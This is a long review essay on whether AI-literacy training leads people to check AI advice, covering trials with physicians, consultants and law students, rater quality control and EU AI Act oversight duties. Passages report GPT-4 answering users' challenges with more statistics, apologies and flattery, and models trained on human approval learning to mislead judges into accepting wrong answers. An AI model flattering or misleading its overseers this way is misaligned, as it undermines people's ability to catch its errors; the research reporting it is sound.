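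| Average score | Animation | Images | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of ChatGPT, 0 to 5 | 4.13 | 3.7 | 3.14 |
| Trust in ChatGPT, 1 to 5 | 2.58 | 2.84 | 3.17 |
| Intention to ask riskier questions, 1 to 5 | 2.42 | 2.69 | 3.12 |
| Intention to ask less risky questions, 1 to 5 | 3.94 | 3.90 | 3.89 |

People who saw the materials became less willing to ask ChatGPT to interpret a blood test or say whether their symptoms called for a doctor, but were just as willing to ask it what a blood test measures. The Estonian results did not show this selectiveness. It probably arose here because people learned from the materials which questions were risky. A publisher could similarly tell its reviewers which kinds of claims its AI most often gets wrong.

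However, Ayre and colleagues only asked people what they would do, and they acknowledge that changed intentions may not change behaviour. The trial was also about whether to put a question to ChatGPT at all, not whether to check its reply. Someone could decide never to ask it for a diagnosis and still believe everything it says about a medicine.

Even when teaching is more active, researchers still need to observe how people behave afterwards. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), an experiment on persuasion, people played the part of a language model going through its training. Afterwards, these 141 people rated their own AI literacy higher than 133 people in a control group did (55.2 against 51.4 on average). Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, possibly because both had learned about AI's limitations. The role-play evidently made people feel better informed, but that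 is weak evidence that they would open a source to check an answer.

### Encouraging distrust

If teaching often lowers trust, telling people to be suspicious might be a simpler way to do the same. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tried this with 131 people in Germany and online. They sorted 216 images into two categories, first alone and then, in a later session, with advice from what they believed was an AI system. Some sorted geometric shapes, and others decided whether pictures were real or AI-generated. The advice was right about 90 per cent of the time at first, fell to 45 per cent over three blocks of images, and then recovered.

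Peters and Scharlau told all participants that the system was good but could make mistakes. They told half to use its advice and the other half to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it. They also told the cautioned group that human intuition is a useful guide to possible errors.

| | Neutral instruction | Sceptical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong advice | 46.0% | 44.2% |
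| Accepted right advice | 85.9% | 85.1% |
| Gain in d′ from having advice | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The sceptical instruction barely changed how often people followed wrong advice. In a more detailed analysis, people who received it benefited slightly less from right advice, while any protection against wrong advice was too small to be certain of. The results varied between the four versions of the experiment, and only one favoured scepticism.

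Bad advice changed how people felt more than the instruction did. Participants trusted the system less after its advice got worse, and their confidence did not fully return when the advice improved, according to a summary by TRR 318, a research project at Paderborn University. But they sorted the images no better after the period of bad advice than before it. People who trusted the system more gained more from its right advice and lost more from its wrong advice, so lowering everyone's trust would have both a benefit and a drawback.

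The participants could consult only the image, and the instruction recommended intuition instead of a method of checking. The experiment is therefore evidence against making people generally suspicious, for example by telling the publisher's reviewer to distrust AI summaries. It isn't evidence against giving them a specific check, such as looking up the third reference in each summary.

Warnings did somewhat better in the three experiments reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). Participants pretended to be doctors and diagnosed an imaginary disease by judging whether a tissue sample contained more dark or more light cells. An AI system advised them on 60 samples and consistently made one kind of mistake. Participants then judged another 25 samples without the system. In the first experiment, people who had read that the system was wrong 20 per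 cent of the time followed its mistaken advice less than people who had read that it was right 80 per cent of the time, although the two statements mean the same thing.

The third experiment included people who worked without the AI throughout, which shows how well participants could do the task by themselves.

| Share of errors | Warned, with AI | Not warned, with AI | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| On samples the AI got wrong | 32% | 35% | 4% |
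| Later, when everyone worked alone | 15% | 24% | 6% |

These participants had the skill to check the AI, since the cells were on the screen and people without the AI almost never misjudged them. Yet when the AI's wrong advice appeared beside the same samples, people made about eight times as many errors, even after a warning. The warning did little to make them trust their own judgment while they could see the advice, but it seems to have made them less likely to keep making the AI's mistake later, when they worked without it.

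### Can knowing about AI make people overconfident?

Some people worry that teaching could backfire by making users feel too competent to need to check. The evidence most often cited for this is *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), in which 246 American adults attempted 20 logic problems from a law school entrance test, consulting ChatGPT at least once on each. On average, participants thought they had solved 16.5 correctly, but they had solved 13.0. ChatGPT alone averaged about 13.7.

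Participants who rated their own technical understanding of AI more highly tended to overestimate their results by more, but the correlation was only .21. On the same bell-curve assumption as before, about 57 of every 100 people in the top half for technical understanding would be in the top half for overestimation. For critical appraisal, the part of AI literacy closest to what a reviewer needs, the correlation was .10 and could be due to chance. These correlations don't support a statement as strong as "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence", which Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, makes in Aalto University's announcement of the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*.

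Fernandes and colleagues also didn't teach participants anything, and they measured AI literacy by asking people to rate themselves. People who generally think well of their own abilities will tend to overrate both their knowledge of AI and their score on a logic test. That alone could produce the correlation, even if learning about AI has no effect on confidence.

Another of their results may matter more for reviewers. Participants were only slightly more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, with average ratings of 82 and 77 out of 100, and those with higher AI literacy were no better at telling the two apart. A reviewer who relies on a feeling of doubt to decide which summaries to check would miss many of the bad ones, and knowing more about AI might not make that feeling more reliable. According to Aalto University, most participants rarely prompted ChatGPT more than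 once per question, and often just copied in the question and accepted the reply.

Knowing how to use chatbots and knowing how to evaluate information may have opposite effects. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people searched for information with a chatbot whose first answer was sometimes wrong. When it was, people who trusted chatbots more or were more familiar with them were less likely to end up with the right answer, while people with higher digital literacy were more likely to. These are again correlations, but they suggest a course that mainly makes people comfortable with chatbots could leave them more vulnerable to errors.

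Teaching people about AI can lead them to rely on it more. *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, a plan for an experiment on bad advice, cites a 2023 study by Pinski and colleagues in which people who had read about AI handed decisions over to it more often, by 14.1 percentage points. That was not necessarily a mistake, because the AI in the 2023 study generally improved people's results. If a publisher's course explains both what an AI system does well and where it fails, some reviewers may check less than before, and they could be right to do so for the parts of the job that the system does reliably.

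## Do professionals with AI training scrutinise its advice?

Professionals with AI training still make worse decisions when the AI's advice is wrong. The most relevant trials, which Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and his colleagues ran with physicians in Pakistan, can't show whether training made the physicians more careful, because everyone recruited had taken an AI course. In experiments that trained only some of the professionals or students, the training seems mainly to have led people to rely on AI more.

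### Trained physicians and wrong advice

For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi's team recruited 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions. They could use their normal reference sources and, if they wished, read recommendations from ChatGPT running GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive recommendations with serious errors inserted for three of the patients. The other 22 received unaltered recommendations.

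Under the trial's preregistered plan, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar et al., 2025), physicians earned marks for plausible diagnoses, for findings that supported or opposed each one, for their final diagnosis and for sensible next steps.

| Average per case | Unaltered advice | Advice wrong in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct final diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

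After statistical adjustment, the gap in reasoning scores was 14.0 percentage points, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's cases came with good advice. If those physicians did as well as the first group on the three unaltered cases, they got only about 62 per cent of the final diagnoses right on the other three, a drop of about 29 points.

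The trial is good evidence that physicians can still be misled by bad AI advice after 20 hours of training. It doesn't show that the training failed, because it included no untrained physicians, who might have done much worse.

It also doesn't show how often the physicians checked. Under the registered plan, a larger gap in scores counts as a sign of stronger automation bias, but some physicians may have checked and still lost marks. In the Berlin experiments, some people followed a false diagnosis even after looking at all the evidence against it.

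NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 per cent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. This is the closest thing to a record of their behaviour, but it doesn't show how many checked the advice. It suggests that wrong advice did more damage among the physicians who read it than the averages imply, because it can't have misled those who never did. If the 70 per cent read it for every case, the average drop of 29 points would be about 41 points among them.

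### Would a colleague's mistake have done the same harm?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information harms diagnostic reasoning whatever its source. If a colleague's mistaken opinion would have lowered the scores just as much, the result may be weak evidence about people's attitude to machines. Physicians who are as easily misled by a referral letter as by a chatbot may also need practice in questioning any suggested diagnosis more than lessons on how chatbots fail.

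The objection is right that the trial can't show whether the physicians would have caught the same errors from a human source, because nobody received them from one. But these physicians had spent 20 hours learning about AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and they were free to ignore its advice. If a hospital relies on them to catch ChatGPT's mistakes, missing those mistakes is a problem even if they would also miss a colleague's.

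### How to find out whether the training helps

An experiment with four groups could answer the question. Researchers would randomly assign physicians to take either the AI course or an equally long course on something else. Half of each group would then get sound advice, and half would get advice with planted errors. The effect of training on resistance to errors would be

benefit of training = marks untrained physicians lose to wrong advice − marks trained physicians lose to it.

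Qazi and his colleagues measured only the second quantity, which was 11.6 points before adjustment. The table combines their result with three invented results for untrained physicians.

| | Sound advice | Wrong in three cases | Loss | Benefit of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained (actual result) | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 | |
| Untrained, if training helps | 84.9% | 61.3% | 23.6 | 12.0 |
| Untrained, if it changes nothing | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 | 0 |
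| Untrained, if it backfires | 84.9% | 79.3% | 5.6 | −6.0 |

The trial's results are compatible with all three possibilities. The experiment would also have to compare trained and untrained physicians who got sound advice. If the trained physicians did worse, the course might have made them suspicious of all AI advice, as the text about ChatGPT's weaknesses seems to have done to the Estonian students.

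Scores alone would still not distinguish skill from willingness, so software should log what physicians look up between reading the advice and giving their diagnosis. To test the objection about colleagues, the researchers could give additional groups the same errors but attribute them to a doctor.

Such an experiment would need about 200 physicians to detect an 8-point difference between the losses of trained and untrained physicians. According to the registered plan, 50 should be enough to detect an 8-point difference between sound and wrong advice, but comparing losses would require twice as many groups, each twice as large.

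### When the model does better than the physician

Doubting advice can lead to worse decisions when the advice is better than one's own judgement. In an earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians with AI training diagnosed up to six cases each. Those who could consult a language model scored an average of 71.4 per cent, compared with 42.6 per cent for those with only conventional resources. The adjusted difference was 27.5 points (95 per cent confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2).

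The model did even better on its own, scoring 11.5 points more than the physicians who used it. A physician who just copied its answers would probably have outscored most of them. The physicians can't have lost those points just by checking its answers, but they could have lost them by rejecting good ones. Part of the model's lead may also come from thoroughness, since the marking scheme gave points for evidence for and against each diagnosis.

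Copying all of the model's advice would also have been a mistake. According to LUMS, the Lahore university where Qazi works, physicians outperformed the model in 31 per cent of cases. Qazi said these cases involved warning signs and contextual details that the model seemed to have missed. Physicians would therefore have done best to accept most of its advice and recognise the minority of cases where they knew better, which requires telling good advice from bad rather than being sceptical of all of it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the team's later trial, describes the goal as matching scrutiny to the accuracy of the advice.

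Even partly wrong advice may be better than none. Physicians who received wrong advice from a model in half the cases scored 73.3 per cent in the later trial, compared with 42.6 per cent for those who had no model in the earlier one. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two trials involved different physicians and perhaps cases of different difficulty.

LUMS concludes from the earlier trial that access to AI is not sufficient and that training in evaluating its output is essential. That may be true, but the trial didn't test it, because again every physician had taken the course. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found no reliable benefit from giving American physicians access to GPT-4. The Pakistani physicians gained much more, and their training may be the reason, but they also worked in a different health system and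 may have had more room to improve.

### Experiments that varied the training

About ten minutes of training raised the share of law students who chose to use a language model in an exam from 26 to 41 per cent (Chen and Bao, 2026, *Training for Technology*). The study randomly assigned 164 students to take the exam with no AI, with optional access to the model, or with optional access after training. The exam asked them to spot the legal issues in a set of facts. Trained students scored about a third of a letter grade higher than untrained students who had access (p = .027). Access without training did not improve grades.

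Chen and Bao tried to work out whether training raised grades by persuading more students to use the model or by helping those who would have used it anyway to use it better. Their estimates favour the first, though with a lot of uncertainty. The training therefore seems to have made students more willing to use AI, and the higher grades suggest that this mostly helped them. But greater use and better grades don't show that students checked the model's output.

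An experiment with management consultants shows how the same kind of training could do harm. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports on 758 Boston Consulting Group employees, who worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an overview of how to write prompts. About half did product-development tasks that suited GPT-4. The rest analysed a business case that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly.

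| | GPT-4 and overview | GPT-4 only | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable tasks: quality of work | 5.86 | 5.68 | 4.38 |
| Unsuitable case: correct answers | 60% | 71% | 84% |
| Unsuitable case: average time | 26 minutes | 31 minutes | 38 minutes |
| Unsuitable case: rated coherence of the answer | 7.33 | 6.90 | 5.86 |

GPT-4 clearly misled the consultants who used it on the unsuitable case. It is less certain that the overview made this worse. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as that between 60 and 71 per cent about one time in twelve, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 point better with the overview to 22 points worse. Consultants who had seen the overview also spent about five minutes less on the case than those with GPT-4 alone, a difference that is harder to attribute to chance (p = .02, calculated from the published averages). They may have looked less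 closely at the evidence, or they may only have written faster.

The overview taught people to get more out of GPT-4, not to check its output, so the result isn't evidence against training people to check. But many AI-literacy courses teach both, as the Pakistani physicians' course did, and lessons in prompting could offset some of the benefit of lessons in evaluation. The consultants also had little to warn them because, according to a summary from Harvard Business School, professionals get no obvious signal of which tasks the AI will do badly.

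The consultants who were most often wrong also wrote the answers rated most coherent, which suggests that a manager would have had trouble noticing the problem too.

Some consultants did question GPT-4, but their method gave them no independent evidence. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of 72 consultants who were choosing which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in, and who tried to validate GPT-4's suggestions by challenging it in the chat. GPT-4 responded with more statistics supporting its original answer, then with apologies and flattery, and then with a wider range of arguments. These consultants were evidently willing to make an effort, so they needed a better method. The researchers recommend teaching employees to check facts outside the chat.

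In public administration, the available evidence is mostly about productivity. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026) describes a course for civil servants in Brazil's Federal District and reports productivity gains in two government cases. Under the course's method, the AI is an assistant and the civil servant remains responsible. These gains are not evidence that civil servants act on that principle, and some of the time saved could come from checking less.

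### Experience as a substitute for training

Research on radiologists compares professionals by experience rather than by AI training. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, showing them suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

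| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the AI's suggestion was correct. The very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to give the correct rating when the suggestion was wrong, but they still misrated more than half of those mammograms.

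Experience may have made the radiologists better at seeing that a suggestion was wrong, more willing to trust their own reading, or both. The evidence against each suggestion was in the image itself, so there was no separate checking step, such as opening a source, that researchers could have logged. The result also doesn't mean that a course could provide the same protection, because years of reading mammograms teach people about mammograms as well as about mistakes. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) also tested radiologists with wrong AI results, but varied how the software displayed and stored the results rather than what the radiologists had learned.

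### What lawyers and law students report

Surveys about checking rely on people's own accounts of their behaviour. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) surveyed a convenience sample of 380 law students in India. Students who had come across AI-invented citations several times rated how often they verified citations at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had never come across one.

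John and colleagues suggest that students may start checking citations after they encounter a fake one, which would fit the Berlin finding that people became more careful after seeing an automated aid fail. But checking could equally be how students discover fakes, since a student who never looks up a citation is unlikely to learn that it is invented. Some of the 80 students who reported no fakes may have read many without noticing. John and colleagues acknowledge that a survey taken at one time can't establish whether the checking or the discovery came first.

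Knowing the risk did not reliably lead students to check AI outputs. About 82 per cent knew that submitting invented cases to an Indian court could lead to consequences for contempt of court, yet 53 per cent said they cross-checked AI outputs only sometimes. Of the students surveyed, 71 per cent had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI, but the survey did not compare their checking with that of students who had.

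Students who do look up a citation may also stop once they find that the case exists. *Before You Trust the Output*, from the legal education newsletter vaill, describes a class exercise in which students searched a legal brief for planted errors. They caught citations to cases that don't exist but missed misleading quotations from real ones. The exercise measured skill rather than willingness to check, because the students knew they were supposed to look for errors. It suggests that a lawyer could confirm that every cited case exists and still file a brief that misstates the law.

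Factor, a company that trains lawyers to use AI, surveyed 200 professionals in law firms and companies' legal departments. It has a commercial interest in finding that lawyers need help. More than 80 per cent of legal teams reported broad access to AI tools, but fewer than a third said they were very confident about using them for legal work, according to Bloomberg Government's *We Trained 3,000 Lawyers in Generative AI. Here’s What We Learned* (2026). The article adds that some lawyers are unsure how to verify what the tools produce. Training could well make them more confident, but a lawyer who is unsure of an AI tool may check its work more often than one who has just passed a course.

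## What are paid raters and appointed overseers trained to do?

AI companies train raters largely to give the same answers as the company's staff, and some then hide tests in the raters' ordinary work. From December 2027 at the earliest, the European Union's AI Act will require the people who oversee high-risk systems to be competent and trained, but with one narrow exception, it won't require evidence that they check anything.

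### How companies choose raters

OpenAI and Meta have both described in detail how they selected raters, although the accounts are a few years old. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and his colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Applicants flagged sensitive text and ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers compared the results with their own. The pass mark was about 75 per cent agreement on each task. Successful applicants received detailed instructions and could ask questions in a shared chat room.

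Meta's *Llama 2* (2023), by Hugo Touvron and colleagues, describes four tests:

1. a timed test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing
2. 42 questions on sensitive topics, ranking answers and writing them, with a pass mark of 80 per cent agreement with Meta's criteria
3. 31 questions on grading and ranking answers, of which applicants had to match Meta's team on more than 26
4. at least six written answers, which Meta's staff marked

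These exams measure maximum performance, because applicants know they are being tested. They also mostly reward agreeing with the company rather than finding errors. An applicant can agree with Meta's staff about which of two answers is clearer without looking up any facts.

High agreement doesn't prove that raters are right, either. OpenAI's raters agreed about 73 per cent of the time. If every comparison had one right answer and raters made mistakes independently, each would have to be right about 84 per cent of the time to produce that figure (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73). But raters who don't check make the same mistakes. Two raters who never open a source will both accept a convincing fake citation, which raises their agreement score.

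OpenAI also hired a second group of raters from the same suppliers without giving them the entry exam. These raters agreed with one another about 77 per cent of the time, slightly more often than those who had passed the exam. The exam may have selected people who were better in other ways, such as at handling sensitive subjects, but it evidently wasn't necessary for consistent rankings.

### How companies watch raters' ordinary work

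Once raters start work, companies can use several methods to see whether they keep up the standard.

| Method | Does the rater know which items count? | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Entry exam | Yes | Ability |
| Practice with reference answers and feedback | Yes | Ability |
| Several raters judging the same ordinary item | Usually not | Consistency in ordinary work |
| Hidden items with known answers | Not unless she recognises them | Accuracy in ordinary work |
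| Audit of finished work | No | Whatever the auditor looks for |

Hidden items are the raters' equivalent of the publisher's planted errors. Crowdwork platforms, which divide large jobs into small paid tasks, often call them gold questions. Workers may have to pass a set of them to start a job, then answer more mixed in with the ordinary tasks. The platform can remove workers who get too many wrong.

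Gold questions have weaknesses. The company has to know the right answers, so it may choose clear-cut items that are easier than the rest of the job. It also can't use the same questions for long. Alessandro Checco, Jo Bates and Gianluca Demartini showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (2020) that workers who pool information can identify likely gold questions, because the set is limited and the questions recur. They can then answer those carefully and rush the others.

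A few gold questions also give only a rough estimate of one rater's accuracy. If one item in 20 is gold, a rater who judges 200 items in a week sees ten gold items. If she gets eight right, the 95 per cent confidence interval for her true accuracy on such items runs from about 44 to 97 per cent. The company would need several weeks of results to tell a careful rater from a careless one.

Audits only measure what their criteria cover. At Meta, content managers reviewed writers' answers before the company trained Llama 2 on them. They approved answers that fitted the conversation, followed the prompt, had no writing errors and broke no safety rules. A writer could meet all these criteria without looking anything up. To find out whether writers checked their facts, the auditors would have had to verify the facts themselves or record which sources the writers opened.

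### Time limits, pay and chatbots

A rater who is willing to check may not have time. *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart*, a 2025 investigation by The Guardian, includes a rater's account of her time limit falling from 30 minutes per task to 15. In those 15 minutes she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of roughly 500 words. Accounts like hers describe some raters' experience, but they don't measure how many errors the shorter limit caused.

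Some raters have also had to judge answers they weren't qualified to check. In *Google's Gemini is forcing contractors to rate AI responses outside their expertise* (2024), TechCrunch reported that the contractor GlobalLogic had stopped letting raters skip prompts that required specialist knowledge. Raters instead had to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked the expertise. Google replied that raters also assess things like style and format. That is reasonable, but a rater who can judge only the style of a medical answer may give a high rating to one that is well written but wrong.

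In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge answers to reading-comprehension questions and programming problems. The answers came from models before and after training that rewarded answers people were likely to approve. People accepted wrong answers more often after the models were trained this way, by about 24 percentage points for reading and 18 for programming, although the models had not become better at the tasks. The researchers didn't vary the time limit, so the result doesn't show that more time would have prevented the mistakes, but it suggests that raters who learned to spot an earlier model's errors may find a later model's errors harder to see.

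How raters are paid can affect how carefully they work. In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009), Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found that paying crowdworkers more per task led them to do more tasks but not to do them better. In a second experiment, with word puzzles, people did better work for less money when they were paid for each completed puzzle instead of each word found. Neither experiment involved checking AI outputs, but a rater paid per summary has a similar reason to hurry.

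Some crowdworkers save time by having a chatbot do the work. Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that 33 to 46 per cent of workers used a language model when asked to summarise research abstracts. In a follow-up study, the estimate was about 30 per cent. It fell by about half when the researchers asked workers not to use language models and made them harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste.

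Those workers were writing text, which researchers can examine for signs that a chatbot wrote it. A rater who only clicks on the better of two answers leaves much less evidence. She could ask a chatbot which to choose and match the reference answers often enough to keep her job, without ever checking the answers herself.

### What EU law requires in December 2026

The AI Act separates providers, which develop AI systems or put them on the market, from deployers, which use them in their work. Three of its articles cover what the people involved should know or be able to do. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July 2026, weakened one and postponed the other two.

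| Duty | Who has it | In force in December 2026? | Would a course certificate be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4: support the development of staff's AI literacy | Providers and deployers | Yes | Probably, and the Commission has said none is needed |
| Article 14: design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of automation bias | Providers | No | No, because the duty concerns the system's design |
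| Article 14(5): have two people separately verify a remote biometric identification before acting on it | Providers and deployers | No | No, because people have to verify each match |
| Article 26(2): give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Deployers | No | Only for the training, and perhaps the competence |

Articles 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act, in areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in certain regulated products. Systems already on the market by then will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030.

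Hardly any of this concerns raters. The European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a Q&A that predates the amendment, includes contractors among the people Article 4 covers. But the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a system reaches the market, so a rater who compares answers from an unreleased model probably falls outside it, even if her choices shape what millions of people later read.

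### Would a course certificate be enough?

Article 4 of the EU AI Act originally required organisations to take measures to ensure "a sufficient level" of AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. The EU justified the change by saying that a strict duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular.

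Even the stricter version of the duty required little proof. The European Commission said employers did not have to measure what their staff knew or obtain certificates, and could keep an internal record of training. It warned, though, that just asking staff to read a system's instructions might not be enough. An employer could presumably meet the weaker version with a sensible course and an attendance list.

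The legal definition of AI literacy also concerns what people know and can do. The amended Act, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, defines it as the "skills, knowledge and understanding" needed to deploy AI in an informed way and be aware of its risks. A reviewer who can explain why chatbots invent citations meets that definition even if she never checks one.

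Article 14 comes closer to addressing willingness, because it names automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. Providers must design high-risk systems so that overseers can "remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely too much on the output. A provider might use an on-screen warning for this. Skitka's crews saw the word "Verify" with every direction and did no better, so a constant reminder may make overseers aware of the bias without making them check more.

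Laux and Ruschemeier object to the Act giving this duty to providers, or at least to providers alone. Providers control the system's design, but overreliance also depends on the overseer's motivation and on how the deployer organises the work. For example, a provider can't stop a hospital from giving a doctor only two minutes per case.

They also think the duty will be hard to enforce, because showing that an overseer relied too much on a system often requires knowing what the right decision would have been, which may be impossible to know in an asylum case. Planted errors could show that an overseer often accepts bad recommendations, but not that she did so in the case before the court.

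Article 26(2) puts more responsibility on deployers, who must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). A course certificate couldn't show that an overseer has the authority to overrule the system. A regulator could reasonably read "support" to include enough time. An overseer who meets all four requirements could still approve every output.

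The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that some teams don't even offer a certificate as proof of oversight, only an organisation chart. Deployers will also have to monitor how the system operates and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Those logs might show that an overseer accepts every recommendation within seconds, but only if they record her actions as well as the system's.

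A regulator could read the law more strictly. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", and the regulator could argue that nobody can know this without testing how overseers behave. The wording allows that reading but doesn't explicitly require such tests. By contrast, the rule on biometric identification explicitly requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under the law.

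### What regulators and critics recommend

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, has published guidance that goes well beyond the Act. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) is a voluntary self-assessment for those institutions. It recommends training on a system's limits, exercises based on known failures and lessons about automation bias. It also recommends observing what overseers do:

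- regularly injecting false or unusual results and recording how accurately and quickly overseers respond
- auditing a sample of decision logs, for example 10 per cent
- measuring how many errors overseers detect and how often they override the system
- testing from time to time how well they decide without the system

An institution that did all this would have much better evidence that its overseers check recommendations than a certificate provides, as long as it also counted how often they rejected good ones.

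The checklist covers working conditions too. It recommends limiting how many cases overseers handle per shift, giving them no other tasks at the same time, and letting them halt the system without fear of reprisal. It also recommends reviewing the oversight procedure whenever the system changes, because an update can make earlier training obsolete.

The EDPS's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) lists "fitting intentions" and "necessary expertise" as separate requirements for an operator. Sterz and colleagues drew the same distinction, which the AI Act's list of competence, training, authority and support leaves out.

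Some critics doubt that better-trained overseers are the answer. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, and that a human signature can make a faulty system look acceptable. Before a government agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to show evidence that its proposed oversight works. CNIL (2024), the French data-protection authority, warns that human intervention can make results worse when people accept a system's suggestions blindly or reject them on principle.

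Defenders of oversight can accept much of this. The EDPS calls oversight an important safeguard but no "silver bullet", and adds that a system needing frequent human correction shouldn't be in use. A person with real authority can still stop a system in a situation its designers didn't foresee, and gives people affected by a bad decision someone to appeal to. McClune (2026) argues in *AI’s human in the loop means you* that the human in the loop "needs a real job", with some cost at the start and larger savings later.

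Green's proposal is compatible with that defence. If human oversight works in a particular office, the office should be able to show it with planted errors and logs. Requiring this would cost more than a training course, which matters for a small company, but the rule need not apply to every use of a chatbot. The case for it is strongest for the high-risk systems that Articles 14 and 26 cover.

### Patriot and AEGIS

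Kahn and colleagues compare how the US Army ran its Patriot missile-defence system with how the Navy ran AEGIS. Both systems track aircraft and missiles by radar, help to identify them and can fire automatically while a person supervises. The comparison shows how much an organisation can influence the people who oversee a machine.

| | Army: Patriot | Navy: AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred way of working | Automatic mode by default | Decisions by people |
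| Training | Criticised as "rote drills" instead of practice in judgement | Warned that identification equipment could fail |
| Staffing | Critics described the operators as inadequately trained | Several qualified sailors help to identify a target |
| Disaster | Friendly fire in 2003, with three deaths | Airliner shot down in 1988, with nearly 300 deaths |

In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the Patriot missile system misidentified friendly aircraft in two incidents that killed three people. In at least one of them, the system was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the attack on the wrongly identified target. One account that Kahn and colleagues quote describes crews who had learned to trust "the system without question".

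In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 while fighting Iranian boats. The ship's AEGIS system had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that people trained to be sceptical of a system can still misread it, especially under extreme stress.

The Army and the Navy differed in their default settings, staffing and rules as well as their training, so comparing them can't show that the Army's training produced too much trust and the Navy's too little. The Army's preference for automatic mode could by itself have made crews passive, however well they had trained. The circumstances also differed, since an incoming ballistic missile leaves a Patriot crew very little time to decide, while the Vincennes was in the middle of a battle.

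It is also impossible to compare error rates, because three shootdowns over 15 years don't show how often each service's crews checked the system or how many mistakes they caught. Kahn and colleagues chose the cases because something had gone wrong, so the many occasions when a crew rightly overruled its equipment are missing.

The Navy manual that warns of faulty identification equipment is from 1991, three years after the shootdown, so it doesn't show what the Vincennes crew had learned. The manual also requires a crew that has little time and receives no correct identification signal to assume that the contact is an enemy, so doubt about the equipment could lead a crew to fire.

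To isolate the effect of training, the services would have to randomly assign similar crews to rote drills or practice in judgement, then give them all the same system, default mode and staffing. Simulated attacks could mix real missiles with planted misidentifications, because a crew that hesitates over every real missile is no safer than one that trusts every radar track.

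## Does checking last after the training ends?

Training can leave people with a skill that lasts at least a year, but it is much less clear that they keep using it unprompted. Ugandan children who had learned to judge health claims still did far better than others on a test a year later. But they were hardly more likely to say they had thought about the basis for the last health claim they heard. Logs of employees' behaviour at an American medical centre showed that training against email fraud made only a small difference.

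The French pupils who practised with a chatbot took their test two days after the workshop, which is too soon to show whether they kept questioning its answers. Studies of related kinds of training have followed people for much longer.

### What a lasting habit would require

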